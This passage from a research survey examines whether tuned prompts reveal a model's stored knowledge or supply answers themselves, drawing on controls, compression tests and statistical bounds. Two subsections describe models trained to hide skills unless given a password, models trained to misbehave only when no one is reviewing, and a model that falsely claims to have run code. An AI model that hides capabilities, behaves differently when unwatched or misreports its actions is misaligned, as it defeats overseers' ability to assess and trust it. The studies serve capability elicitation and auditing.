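| Method | Real labels, trained GPT-2 | Random labels, trained GPT-2 | Real labels, random GPT-2 |
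|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned prefix | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% |

On a GPT-2 with random weights, the tuned prefix barely beat the 12.6% accuracy that comes from always giving the most common label, while both probes did far better. By this test, the prefix looks like the most trustworthy of the three, but with the trained GPT-2 it learned 74.5% of the random labels, more than either probe, and had the lowest selectivity, at 19.8.

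Li and colleagues trust the random model more and conclude that prefixes learn little by themselves. They argue that the random-label score depends on the model as well as the prefix, since it fell to 7.7% when they tried random labels on the random GPT-2. That's true, but it doesn't help the case for tuned prompts. The team made up the labels, so they can't have been stored in GPT-2. The prefix must have supplied the link between words and labels, using the trained network's ability to recognise words. A random network lacks this ability, so it tends to understate what tuning can teach a trained one, as it did with AutoPrompt and the bishops.

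Random labels have their own drawbacks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, and the best strategy is pure memorisation. A prompt that can't memorise arbitrary labels might still pick up a simple pattern like "most of these people speak French", and high selectivity wouldn't rule this out. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be described with the model's help, which penalises a probe for complexity as well as inaccuracy.

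It may be better to design the control around the specific shortcut that is a concern. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help recover the right answer. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which keeps the link between position and success but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes in the paper's main results beat their shuffled versions.

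The equivalent for factual prompts would be to shuffle the answers among the subjects of each relation. "French" would be as common as before, but it would no longer be matched with the right people. Any remaining accuracy would come from the frequency of the answers.

Other researchers have changed which facts they test. Youssef and colleagues describe WIKI-UNI, a set similar to LAMA in which all answers are equally common, and LAMA-UHN, which leaves out facts that are easy to guess from names. Each set deals with one shortcut but can leave another in place. On LAMA-UHN, for example, hand-written prompts scored 21.8% and OptiPrompt 38.4%, but always giving the most common answer still scored 23.8%.

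### The compression test

Another remedy limits the size of the prompt. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, count a text from the training data as memorised only if some prompt shorter than the text makes the model reproduce it exactly. They measure this with a compression ratio:

ratio = number of tokens in the text / number of tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it

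A text counts as memorised if its ratio is above 1. The reasoning is that a short prompt can't contain the whole text, so the rest must come from the weights. There are far too many possible prompts to try them all and find the shortest, so the team used a gradient-based search for hard prompts. The search may miss shorter ones, in which case the test understates memorisation.

They checked the test on Pythia, a family of models with public training data. For the version with 1.4 billion weights, 47% of famous quotations counted as memorised. None of the 100 random token strings did, nor did any of the sentences from news articles published after the models were trained.

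The result for random strings was almost guaranteed. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, there are *V*ⁿ strings of *n* tokens but fewer than *V*ⁿ/(*V* − 1) shorter prompts. Each prompt leads to one output, because the model always picks its most probable next token. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so at most about one random string in 50,000 can have a ratio above 1. The test needs hard prompts because this limit does not apply to soft prompts, where a single vector can hold far more than a token's worth of text.

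The news sentences are a more demanding check, because ordinary English is partly predictable and a good model might need only a few hints to produce a sentence it has never seen. When Schwarzschild and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase the famous quotations, 11% of the paraphrases still counted as memorised. The team stresses the drop from 47% for the original quotations, which suggests that exact wording matters. But Pythia is unlikely to have seen many of those paraphrases word for word, so some of the 11% are probably false positives.

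Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) produced a more direct counterexample in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They tuned a 22-token prompt that made Llama 2 13B output a 23-token remark, an output-to-prompt ratio of 1.05. The basketball player Jalen Brunson made that remark during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model's training. The prompt revealed a good deal of the remark, because it contained several of the same words, including "worst" and "possible scenario".

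Cooper and colleagues relaxed the original test's standard for success, so this isn't quite a failure of that test. They required the model to give the tokens an average probability of at least 0.9, which for 23 tokens can mean as little as a 9% chance of producing the whole remark. They changed the standard because in 11 of their 16 runs with the original software, it reported success for a prompt that did not reproduce the text when they ran the model.

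Short prompts can also produce long outputs that nobody would call memorised. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) gives the example of asking a model to repeat "cat" 1,000 times. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge such cases but consider them outside the scope of a test meant mainly for creative works. The test is also of little use for LAMA, where every answer is a single token, so no prompt with any content could be shorter than the answer.

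### Comparing with matched text

Cooper and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed threshold with a comparison. They run exactly the same procedure on text that the model can't have seen but that otherwise resembles the text in question, such as Wikipedia passages from after the end of training. If *N* such control passages receive scores, the result for a candidate text is

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

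A small *p* means that hardly any of the unseen control texts score as high as the candidate, which is evidence that the model memorised the candidate. If a prompt leaks the answer or the text is easy to predict, the controls score higher too, so the candidate needs a higher score to reach the same *p*.

One experiment used ordinary prompts on OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, and tested it on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the end of its training and 5,000 from after. Given the preceding 50 tokens, the model reproduced the next 10 exactly for 7.54% of the passages it had trained on and 1.84% of those it had not, so predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With 50 tokens to reproduce, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

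This kind of control suits tuned prompts better than a random network does, because it keeps the trained model and changes only whether the model could have learned the answer. A prompt that makes the model always answer "bishop" would score as well on people appointed after training ended as on people appointed before, if bishops were equally common in both groups. The difference between the two scores would then be close to zero, as it should be.

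Finding a good match is the hard part. People who became notable last year may differ from those in an older database in their countries, professions and names, and any such difference could be mistaken for knowledge or hide it. Some material has no match. Cooper and colleagues mention the Sherlock Holmes stories, which are almost certainly in every large model's training data, and there will be no new ones by Arthur Conan Doyle to compare them with. A text that fails the test may also still be in the weights, because the prompt may not have elicited it.

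## Experiments on models that do hold the answer

The random-model controls and audits in the last section show that tuning can produce answers a model never stored. To study the opposite error, underestimating what a model knows, researchers need independent evidence that it holds a fact or skill that an ordinary prompt fails to elicit. They have obtained this evidence by showing the model the passage in which the fact probably appeared during training, or by training the fact or skill into the model.

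### Stored facts that plain questions miss

Calderon and colleagues applied the storage and recall tests described earlier to 13 models. They call a fact encoded if the model passes the storage test, which includes the source passage, and directly known if it passes the recall test, which doesn't. They then repeated the recall test with step-by-step reasoning and used the results to sort the facts into five groups. The table gives the percentage in each group for five of the models.

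| Model | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but not recalled | Neither encoded nor known | Not encoded, but known with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

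GPT-5 had encoded 33.7% of the facts without being able to recall them directly, and reasoning recovered 64% of these. Across the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of such facts, compared with under 20% of facts the models had not encoded.

Calderon and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that reasoning helps models retrieve stored facts. The evidence for the largest models is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because only about 40 facts failed the encoding test for Gemini 3 Pro and about 100 for GPT-5. The contrast may also come partly from the tests themselves. If a model gets a fact right with the passage, it may nearly get it right without the passage, so a little extra help from reasoning is enough.

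Reasoning might also help by making the answers more varied, so that some are right by chance. Calderon and colleagues reject this as the main explanation for models trained to reason, because reasoning made those models' correct answers more consistent. They can't rule out that the models deduced some answers from other facts, but they think this is less likely because none of the questions requires several steps.

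GPT-4.1 and the Gemma models had no special training in reasoning, so the team used the prompt to tell them to reason. This recovered 34% of the facts that GPT-4.1 had encoded but did not directly know, and 21% of those for Gemma 3 27B. The larger Gemma models became more likely to give the right answer at least once in eight tries, but less likely to give it nearly every time. An instruction to reason contains no facts, so a prompt optimiser that adds such an instruction can raise a score without supplying any answers. But the Gemma results suggest that some of the improvement may come from more varied guesses.

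Plain questions understate knowledge of obscure facts the most. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts in the obscure group and 84.6% in the popular one.

Recall also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the questions followed the order of the source text, but 74% when they reversed it. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder for any model, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. Models could therefore often recognise an answer that they had failed to produce.

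Rewording the questions made no detectable difference. The team asked each question once in words close to the source and once in more casual words, and none of 104 statistical comparisons was significant. But on LAMA, adding the word "In" before the gap had raised BERT-base's accuracy on one relation by 20 points. The results may differ because both wordings in the newer study were clear questions, and most of its models had been trained to answer questions. For models like these, an optimiser may bring out more stored knowledge by adding a request for reasoning to the prompt than by rephrasing the question.

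### Whether "encoded" depends on the prompt

The encoding test is itself a prompt, and it gives the model a lot of help. The passages average 116 words. One describes when and where the Scottish band Love and Money formed, lists three of its members and stops just before the bassist's name. A model that had never stored that name might still narrow it down from these clues.

Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent guessing by having a language model select answers that were hard to infer from the passage. Gemma 3 1B passed the encoding test for only 14% of the facts, so most answers aren't obvious from the passages. But stronger models can guess better from the same clues, which may explain some of their higher encoding rates. A good control would use similar passages about events after the end of training, as Cooper and colleagues did in their work on memorised text.

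When the team raised the pass mark so that a model had to give the right answer in more than 99% of its gradable responses, the strongest models still passed for nearly all the facts. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a model could infer the same correct answer from the passage every time.

The test can also miss stored facts. With reasoning, GPT-5 mini answered questions about 3.2% of the facts correctly even though it had failed both encoding tasks for them. It may have inferred the answers, or the passages may have failed to elicit facts the model had stored.

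The encoding test allows only two prompts per fact, whereas Zhao and colleagues wrote 100 templates for each of LAMA's 41 relations, with help from GPT-4, and also varied the subjects' names. Llama 3 8B averaged 34% without worked examples. Its score rose to 71% with the best template for each relation, and to 88% when a fact counted as known if any prompt worked.

The team uses the 88% as an approximate upper limit on what the model stores, but it probably includes lucky hits. Each question had about 260 prompts, and some templates favour particular answers. When the team replaced the subject with meaningless text, one template gave "science" a probability of 53%, compared with an average of 8% across the templates for that relation. If any prompt counts, a model gets credit whenever one happens to favour the right answer.

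Four worked examples in the same template raised the average score from 34% to 73%, while the any-prompt score stayed about the same, at 86%. We would expect this if the examples mostly helped the model produce answers that some prompt could already bring out. They may also have shown the model which answers are common, so we can't attribute the whole 39-point rise to better recall.

### Teaching facts and question forms separately

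With real facts, it is hard to be sure what a model learned in training. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, avoided this problem by inventing countries and capitals. Their main experiment used Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million weights, and had three steps:

1. Train two copies of the model on 1,000 invented capitals. The statement-only copy sees sentences such as "The capital of A is B." The five-form copy sees the same facts as statements, questions, dialogue, commands and entries such as "Capital of A: B."
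2. Train both copies on 1,000 new capitals, using exactly the same text and only statements.
3. Test both copies on 300 of the new capitals, using eight ways of asking.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the eight forms, averaged over eight training runs.

| Prompt | Statement-only copy | Five-form copy |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9 | 16.5 |
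| "The capital of X:" | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| "X capital:" | 0.0 | 22.7 |

The statement-only copy had learned nearly all the capitals, but a tester who used the list form, "- Capital of X:", would conclude that it knew none. Its score with the list form was still zero after training four times as long on the new capitals. Even an ordinary English wording, "X's capital is", retrieved only 3.9% of the facts. A low score with one plain prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

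Changing the end of the list form from a colon to "is" raised the statement-only copy's accuracy from 0% to 94.8%. If an optimiser had found that edit, almost all of the gain would have been recall. The word "is" gives no information about which capital belongs to which country, and favouring a common answer could not have produced the gain because every country had a different capital.

This reasoning works because Jang and colleagues controlled the facts and the edit is simple. In other cases, a gain from tuning may not be recall, even if the model has stored relevant facts. BERT probably stored some facts about the positions people held, but the tuned prompt that made it answer "bishop" for everyone raised its score by 19 points without retrieving anything about the individuals.

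The first stage of training also helped when its facts were useless for the test. Entries that paired countries with the wrong capitals raised later accuracy on the list form from 0% to 63.9%, and training on currencies raised it to 90.0%. The model was learning how to respond to a form of request, separately from the facts. Worked examples in a prompt might help in the same way, even if their answers are useless for the new question.

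The five-form result is narrower than it first appears because one of the training forms, "Capital of A: B", differs from the list form only by the opening dash. The five-form copy still did badly on the two forms least like its training, "X's capital is" and "X capital:". The statement-only copy's performance depended most on how closely the last few words before the answer matched the training sentence. Adding 30 tokens of unrelated text before the request made little difference.

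Jang and colleagues also changed the model's internal state just before the answer. Replacing the state produced by the list form with the one produced by "The capital of X is" raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. A state taken from a question about a different country worked almost as well, at 95.1%, and a random state restored no accuracy.

Much of this effect came from a single vector. The team calculated it by comparing prompts that ended in "is" with prompts that ended in a colon, all of them about "the value of" a country. Adding the vector raised accuracy on the list form from 0% to 92.1%, although the team had used no capitals to calculate it. Soft prompts also change a model's output through added vectors, but at the input. A large gain from such a vector could therefore come from recall alone, although the earlier experiments with random strings show that a vector can also carry the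 answer itself.

These models were small, and the effect varied between them. After statement-only training, Llama-3.2-1B got 4.8% right with the list form, while Qwen2.5-1.5B got 60.3%. Jang and colleagues expect the effect to depend on what a model has already learned about a form of request, so Pythia-410M's near-total failure shouldn't be taken as typical of today's largest models.

### Skills locked behind a password

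Researchers can study a skill by taking a model that already has it and training the model to perform badly unless a set condition holds. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simple version in which the condition is a password in the prompt.

They say that a model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, and that a reasonable prompt must not effectively provide the capability. For example, a prompt for translating French words may ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. The same condition separates elicitation from supplying information.

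In the coding experiment, the team trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights to write good programs when the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" appeared before and after the problem. When this password was missing, they trained it to imitate the much worse programs of a smaller model, Pythia-1B, so it would look weak to someone who didn't know the password. The team also locked skills in mathematics, finding mistakes in code, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

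Fine-tuning often restored the hidden skill with very little data. On tasks that required long answers, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the lost performance, while MMLU took a few hundred examples. A single example program can hardly teach a model to solve a wide range of coding problems, so most of that recovery must have come from eliciting a skill it already had.

The training also unlocked skills that the examples didn't cover. When the team locked both mathematics and coding in one model, training on either usually restored the other, even if the two skills had different passwords. The team then trained locked models on the weak model's poor answers, and accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Those answers could not have taught the models to do better, so the training had probably weakened the lock.

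A search guided only by scores was less reliable. Greenblatt and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers without showing the model any good examples. This recovered most of the skill in coding and in finding mistakes, but it worked poorly for mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, because the model produced too few correct solutions to reward. Prompt optimisers that rely on scores may have the same problem if every candidate prompt scores close to zero, because the scores then give the search little guidance, even when the model has the skill.

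The study offers only a limited comparison between fine-tuning and prompting. The locked model did badly on MMLU even when the prompt included a correctly answered example, but the team had trained it to do badly. They didn't specifically try to make the locks resist clever prompts, and they warn that their models are a poor test of methods that rely on prompting. The results therefore don't show how often worked examples or a tuned prompt would reveal a skill hidden for some other reason.

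These locks may also be easier to undo than natural failures. The team had trained the models directly on the strong behaviour, which may make it easier to bring back than a skill that a model rarely uses. In a toy task, small models that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had learned the task first.

*Activation Flow* (2026) lists several methods that researchers have since used to elicit hidden abilities, most of which change the model's weights or internal states instead of the prompt. One adds random noise to the weights. The noise contains no answers or ways of finding them, so if it raises a model's score by more than chance, the model almost certainly had the ability already.

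### How much training it takes

Fine-tuning can teach a skill as well as elicit one, so researchers have tried to distinguish the two by measuring how much training the model needs. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to 50% of the performance gap in a pretrained model. *Bits That Count* finds that when a model already has an ability, a few bits of information in a single example can often bring out a large part of its best performance. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives a formal framework for separating elicitation from teaching.

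A hundred 16-bit numbers hold at most 1,600 bits. That is very little for a complicated skill but plenty for a simple guessing pattern, which a short prompt can also hold.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of Qwen3-8B to misbehave in different ways, such as ignoring flaws in a user's reasoning, but only when the instructions suggested that nobody would review the answers. They compared each with a control copy that lacked the hidden behaviour. They tried ten kinds of prompt designed to expose the misbehaviour, collecting 100 answers per model for each kind, and could not tell the trained copies from their controls.

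They then trained both kinds of model on 450 open examples of the misbehaviour, while allowing only a fraction *p* of the trainable parameters to change. To see how much this limit holds a model back, they calculate

recovered share = score after training a fraction *p* / score after training all the parameters

When training changed 5% of the parameters, every model that already had a behaviour showed it more strongly than its control did. Changing too few parameters taught the models nothing, and changing too many removed the difference because the controls learned the behaviour too. A high score after unrestricted training would therefore have been weak evidence of what a model could do beforehand.

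The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes produces false claims to have run code. This behaviour did not appear on the team's ordinary test prompts, but other researchers had used a large automated search to find prompts that triggered it. With 5% of the parameters, the recovered share was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for two others that the search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

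Kane and colleagues studied how readily models behave in certain ways, not what facts they know, and they did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit. Their idea could still carry over to tuned prompts. Researchers could limit prompt size and compare the target with a model known to lack the knowledge. Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison in their soft-prompt audit and found no significant difference. However, they tuned each prompt to one known answer, whereas Kane and colleagues scored their models on held-out prompts.

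## Tests on questions the optimiser has not seen

Researchers usually check a tuned prompt by scoring it on questions that weren't used to tune it. If the prompt still improves the score, the improvement probably didn't come from luck or from storing answers to the tuning questions. The prompt may still have supplied a method or pattern that helps with new questions, though.

### Why the winning prompt looks too good

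Suppose an optimiser produces 50 prompts, each of which would get 70% right in the long run, and scores them on 100 validation questions. The standard error of each score, which is roughly how far it typically falls from 70%, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 points

If the errors are independent, the highest of 50 scores will on average be about 2.25 standard errors too high, so the winning prompt should score about 80%. With only four prompts, the winner would score about 75%. Using 400 questions instead of 100 halves the standard error, so the best of 50 prompts would also score about 75%.

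In practice, the errors aren't independent, because all the prompts share the same questions. If those questions happen to be easy, every score goes up and no prompt gains an advantage, so choosing the winner inflates its score only through luck specific to each prompt. When the errors have a correlation of ρ, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, the winner in the example would show about 75% instead of 80%. If all 50 prompts led to identical answers, choosing among them would cause no inflation.

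In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites at a time, and found that about half of the noise variance in a rewrite's measured gain was common to all four.

Prompts usually do differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. In Hu and Tang's model, the real share of the lead over the average candidate is

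s² / (s² + e²)

where *s* is the spread in the prompts' true quality and *e* is the size of the noise specific to each prompt. If *s* is 3 points and *e* is 4.6, the share is 30%. A prompt that beats the average by 10 points on validation should then beat it by about 3 on new questions. In the experiments with 16 validation questions, the real share was between 1% and 51%, depending on the model and task.

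Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimated how large a gain luck alone could produce. They took the difference between the winning and starting prompts' scores on each validation question and shifted these differences to average zero. They then flipped the signs at random, doing this once for each candidate in the search, and kept the best average. They ran this simulation 20,000 times.

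The table compares the results with actual searches on DeepSeek V4 Flash. SkillOpt is an optimiser that edits a document of advice placed before the question, and MATH-500 is a set of maths problems. All figures are in points, but GEPA and SkillOpt used different scores, so their rows aren't directly comparable.

| Search | Candidates | Validation gain | Typical gain from luck | Luck exceeds this 5% of the time | Test gain |
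|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 9 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 20 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 9.1 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 20 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 3 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

The same six-point gain on MATH-500 was unremarkable after 20 attempts and fairly convincing after three, and only the gain after three attempts held up on the test. The simulation treats the candidates as independent, so it probably overstates how large a gain luck can produce. Even so, a gain above the simulation's threshold can fail to carry over to the test. With Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt raised its validation score on HotpotQA by 15.6 points, but the test score fell by 3.2.

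### Reusing a small validation set

Many optimisers score new prompts on the same validation questions in every round. Hu and Tang studied this with a simple loop of 20 rounds. In each round, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of its instruction, and the loop adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction on the validation set. The tasks were sorting questions by the type of answer they call for (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by topic (Banking77), and school maths (GSM8K).

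With 16 validation questions, the final validation score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 unseen questions. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher. A larger validation set also led to better prompts on TREC, where the smaller model's real gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but not on GSM8K. After the first rewrite, most new versions were worse than the one they were meant to replace, so the loop had many chances to accept a worse prompt because of a lucky score.

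GEPA's validation scores were also too high. The table gives average gains for Qwen3.5-4B with 16 validation questions.

| Task | Gain on the validation set | Gain on 600 unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation questions, the two gains differed by at most three points. But the prompts were no better, apparently because scoring each one took more work and GEPA tried far fewer. MIPROv2 did benefit on TREC, where its real gain was 11.4 points with 256 questions and 5.8 with 16. Agrawal and colleagues reported GEPA's results on separate test sets, so these findings don't mean their published gains are inflated.

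Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for adopting a new prompt, including statistical tests, but none reliably improved the final result. They measured the gain better by scoring the first and last prompts on 64 questions the optimiser had not seen. This removed the average bias, but a single estimate was still typically off by about six points, so the method can detect a false gain of 20 points but not one of three.

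### How many questions are enough

Statistical bounds put a limit on how far luck can push a score. For one prompt chosen in advance and *n* independently drawn questions, the probability that measured accuracy exceeds true accuracy by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). With *K* prompts, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most *K* times as large. Setting that probability to δ and solving for ε gives

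ε = √((ln K + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

With probability at least 1 − δ, none of the *K* scores is too high by more than ε, so the winning prompt's score isn't either. The table uses δ = 0.05 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

| Prompts counted | ln *K* | Margin with 100 questions | Questions needed for a 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 points | 150 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 17 points | 300 |
| All 50-token prompts | 541 | 165 points | 27,200 |

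Going from one prompt to 20 widens the margin only slightly because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of prompts, *K*. Counting every possible 50-token prompt gives a margin of 165 percentage points, which is useless because the score can't exceed 100%.

It isn't always clear which value of *K* to use. The figure for 20 prompts is valid if someone fixed the list before seeing any validation scores. Most optimisers write new prompts in response to earlier scores, so luck affects which prompts are on the list. The safe choice is then to count every prompt the search might have written, which can make the bound useless again. A test set used only once, on the final prompt, avoids the problem because *K* is 1.

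In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) get tighter bounds by treating some prompts as more plausible than others. Before tuning, a language model assigns every possible prompt a probability *P*. The bound for a chosen prompt then uses −ln *P* as its penalty, where the simple bound uses ln *K*. This penalty is small for a short, natural instruction, which has a fairly high probability, and large for a long or strange one.

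One experiment used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify online comments as hate speech. The language model that set the probabilities was given a one-sentence description of the task. The search for the prompt with the best guarantee selected "Is this hate speech?", which had a penalty of 17.4. This prompt got 13.1% of the 160 tuning examples and 11.2% of the test examples wrong. The bound guaranteed an error rate of at most 46.8%, with 90% confidence.

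Searching for accuracy alone produced a much longer question that listed religion, ethnicity and other characteristics. Its penalty was 83.3, and the bound on its error was above 100%. Its error rate looked better on the tuning examples, at 8.7%, but was 14.1% on the test examples. This is one small dataset, and even the best bound is far above the measured error, but the result is consistent with the idea that plain prompts are less likely to fit accidental patterns in the tuning data.

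Yu and colleagues prove that, without such assumptions, the number of questions has to grow in proportion to the length of the prompt. Their upper bound on the gap between the sample and the whole population, for prompts of up to *L* tokens from a vocabulary of *T*, is

(√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ))) / √N

where *N* is the number of questions. The numbers it gives aren't practical. For 50 tokens and a 10-point margin, it requires about 450,000 questions, far more than the simple count above.

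The lower bound is the more interesting half of the result. With a sample of 100 questions and a vocabulary of 50,000, Yu and colleagues can construct a transformer and a set of questions for which a 40-token prompt will probably score at least 90 points higher on the sample than on the whole population. The prompt encodes which 100 questions to answer correctly. The proof doesn't show that trained models behave this way, but it does mean that no general theorem can guarantee that a long prompt tuned on a few questions will work on others, so researchers have to test it.

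### Answers that change in both directions

The gap between validation and test scores is often moderate. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, used GPT-5 to tune prompts for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini on five benchmarks, with at most three rounds of rewriting. In the 17 runs that produced a new prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 points on the test. Twelve runs improved on validation. Nine of those also improved on the test, and the other three each answered one fewer test question correctly.

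Mitra and Mahmud also counted how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. The table shows some of their test results. Hearsay is a yes/no task about whether a statement counts as hearsay under US law, and the MMLU row combines six exam subjects.

| Task and target model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
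| Hearsay, GPT-4o-mini | 71.4% | 69.4% | 8 | 9 | 49 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | 71.4% | 73.5% | 7 | 6 | 49 |
| MMLU, GPT-4o-mini | 75.1% | 77.2% | 31 | 23 | 393 |
| IFBench, GPT-4.1 Mini | 42.9% | 66.7% | 12 | 2 | 42 |
| PUPA, GPT-4.1 Mini | 44.7% | 71.1% | 10 | 0 | 38 |

If a prompt only brought out more of what a model knew, we would expect few right answers to turn wrong. The results on PUPA and IFBench come close to this pattern, but those from the two hearsay runs don't. GPT-4o-mini answered 26 of the 49 hearsay questions correctly with both prompts and 43 with at least one. Neither figure is a reliable measure of its knowledge, because the higher one includes lucky guesses and the lower one may leave out questions where one of the prompts misled the model. Someone tossing a coin twice for each question would be right at least once on about three quarters of the questions.

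A model's answers can also change even when the prompt stays the same. Mitra and Mahmud ran GPT-4o-mini twice with the same prompt on 42 IFBench questions, and one result changed. Editing the prompt changed ten results, so random variation probably accounts for only a small part of the changes on that benchmark.

The hearsay task also shows that accuracy on a small validation set may be a poor guide to accuracy on new questions. In five of ten further runs with GPT-4o-mini, the optimiser received a report of which answers its last edit had changed. Validation accuracy rose by 4.8 points on average with the report and 2.4 without it, but test accuracy fell by 5.3 and 5.7 points respectively.

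### When the test set affects the prompt

A test set is only useful if its results don't influence the prompt. Mitra and Mahmud showed how much this matters by running an earlier version of their optimiser twice on the hearsay task. With the 64 test questions held back, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 73.4%, or three more correct answers. When the optimiser received those questions as feedback, accuracy rose to 95.3%, or 17 more correct answers than at the start. The target model's knowledge was the same both times. This was a single comparison, but the difference is too large to be ordinary noise.

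People can cause a milder version of the same problem by editing a prompt, checking the test score and editing again. In *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* (2026), Tom Silver demonstrates this with two prompts for GPT-4.1 on ten planning problems. He edited one until the model solved 80% of them and the other until it solved only 30%. The worse prompt looks sensible, with a request for step-by-step planning and an example of the answer format. In the better one, he asks the model to narrate the plan as a story. A reader who saw either prompt in a paper couldn't tell how much it had been edited. With only ten problems, some of the 50-point difference may be due to chance, which repeated editing exploits.

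This may be common even among people who don't intend to cheat. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for uses such as search. It compared each published score with the scores the same model got from a range of plausible prompts, and most of the published scores were above the median. A developer who reports the score from the prompt that worked best during development will produce this pattern. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) compares the practice to p-hacking, in which researchers adjust an analysis until it gives a statistically significant result.

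The simplest remedy is to decide in advance how to use the test set. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes three attempts to tune prompts for checking AI-written clinical notes. New prompts repeatedly gained five to seven points on a selection set of 20 consultations, but these gains were not confirmed on 47 held-out consultations. The rule in the later attempts was to save a new prompt only if it won on the held-out set, and none did. The prompt from the first attempt, chosen under a looser rule, later raised false alarms in 21.9% of cases on new data.

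*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes another approach for researchers who use language models to label data. They would register their prompt publicly, then repeat the analysis on the first suitable model released afterwards. Because the prompt is fixed before that model is released, nobody can have adjusted it to suit the model's mistakes.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* that the score of one winning prompt is often the wrong thing to report, because someone comparing models may care more about how well the whole procedure of tuning and choosing a prompt works on new questions. Their method freezes a shortlist of prompts and takes a pool of questions that the optimiser hasn't used. It splits the pool many times, each time using one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them, and averages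 the results. In tests on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the method sometimes changed the conclusion about whether tuning had helped.

The weighting makes their estimate harder to compare with an ordinary test score. With the setting they used, two prompts that score 80% and 70% get weights of about 52% and 48%, so the estimate is close to the shortlist's average score. It can be lower than the winner's score even if the winner really is better.

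### A gain that held on new topics

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging case in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. Their agent, based on GPT-5.4, searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. They used GEPA to tune its two main prompts, with 24 training tasks and 24 validation tasks. The score is zero if the answer is wrong and otherwise depends on the quality of the citations, as judged mostly by other language models.

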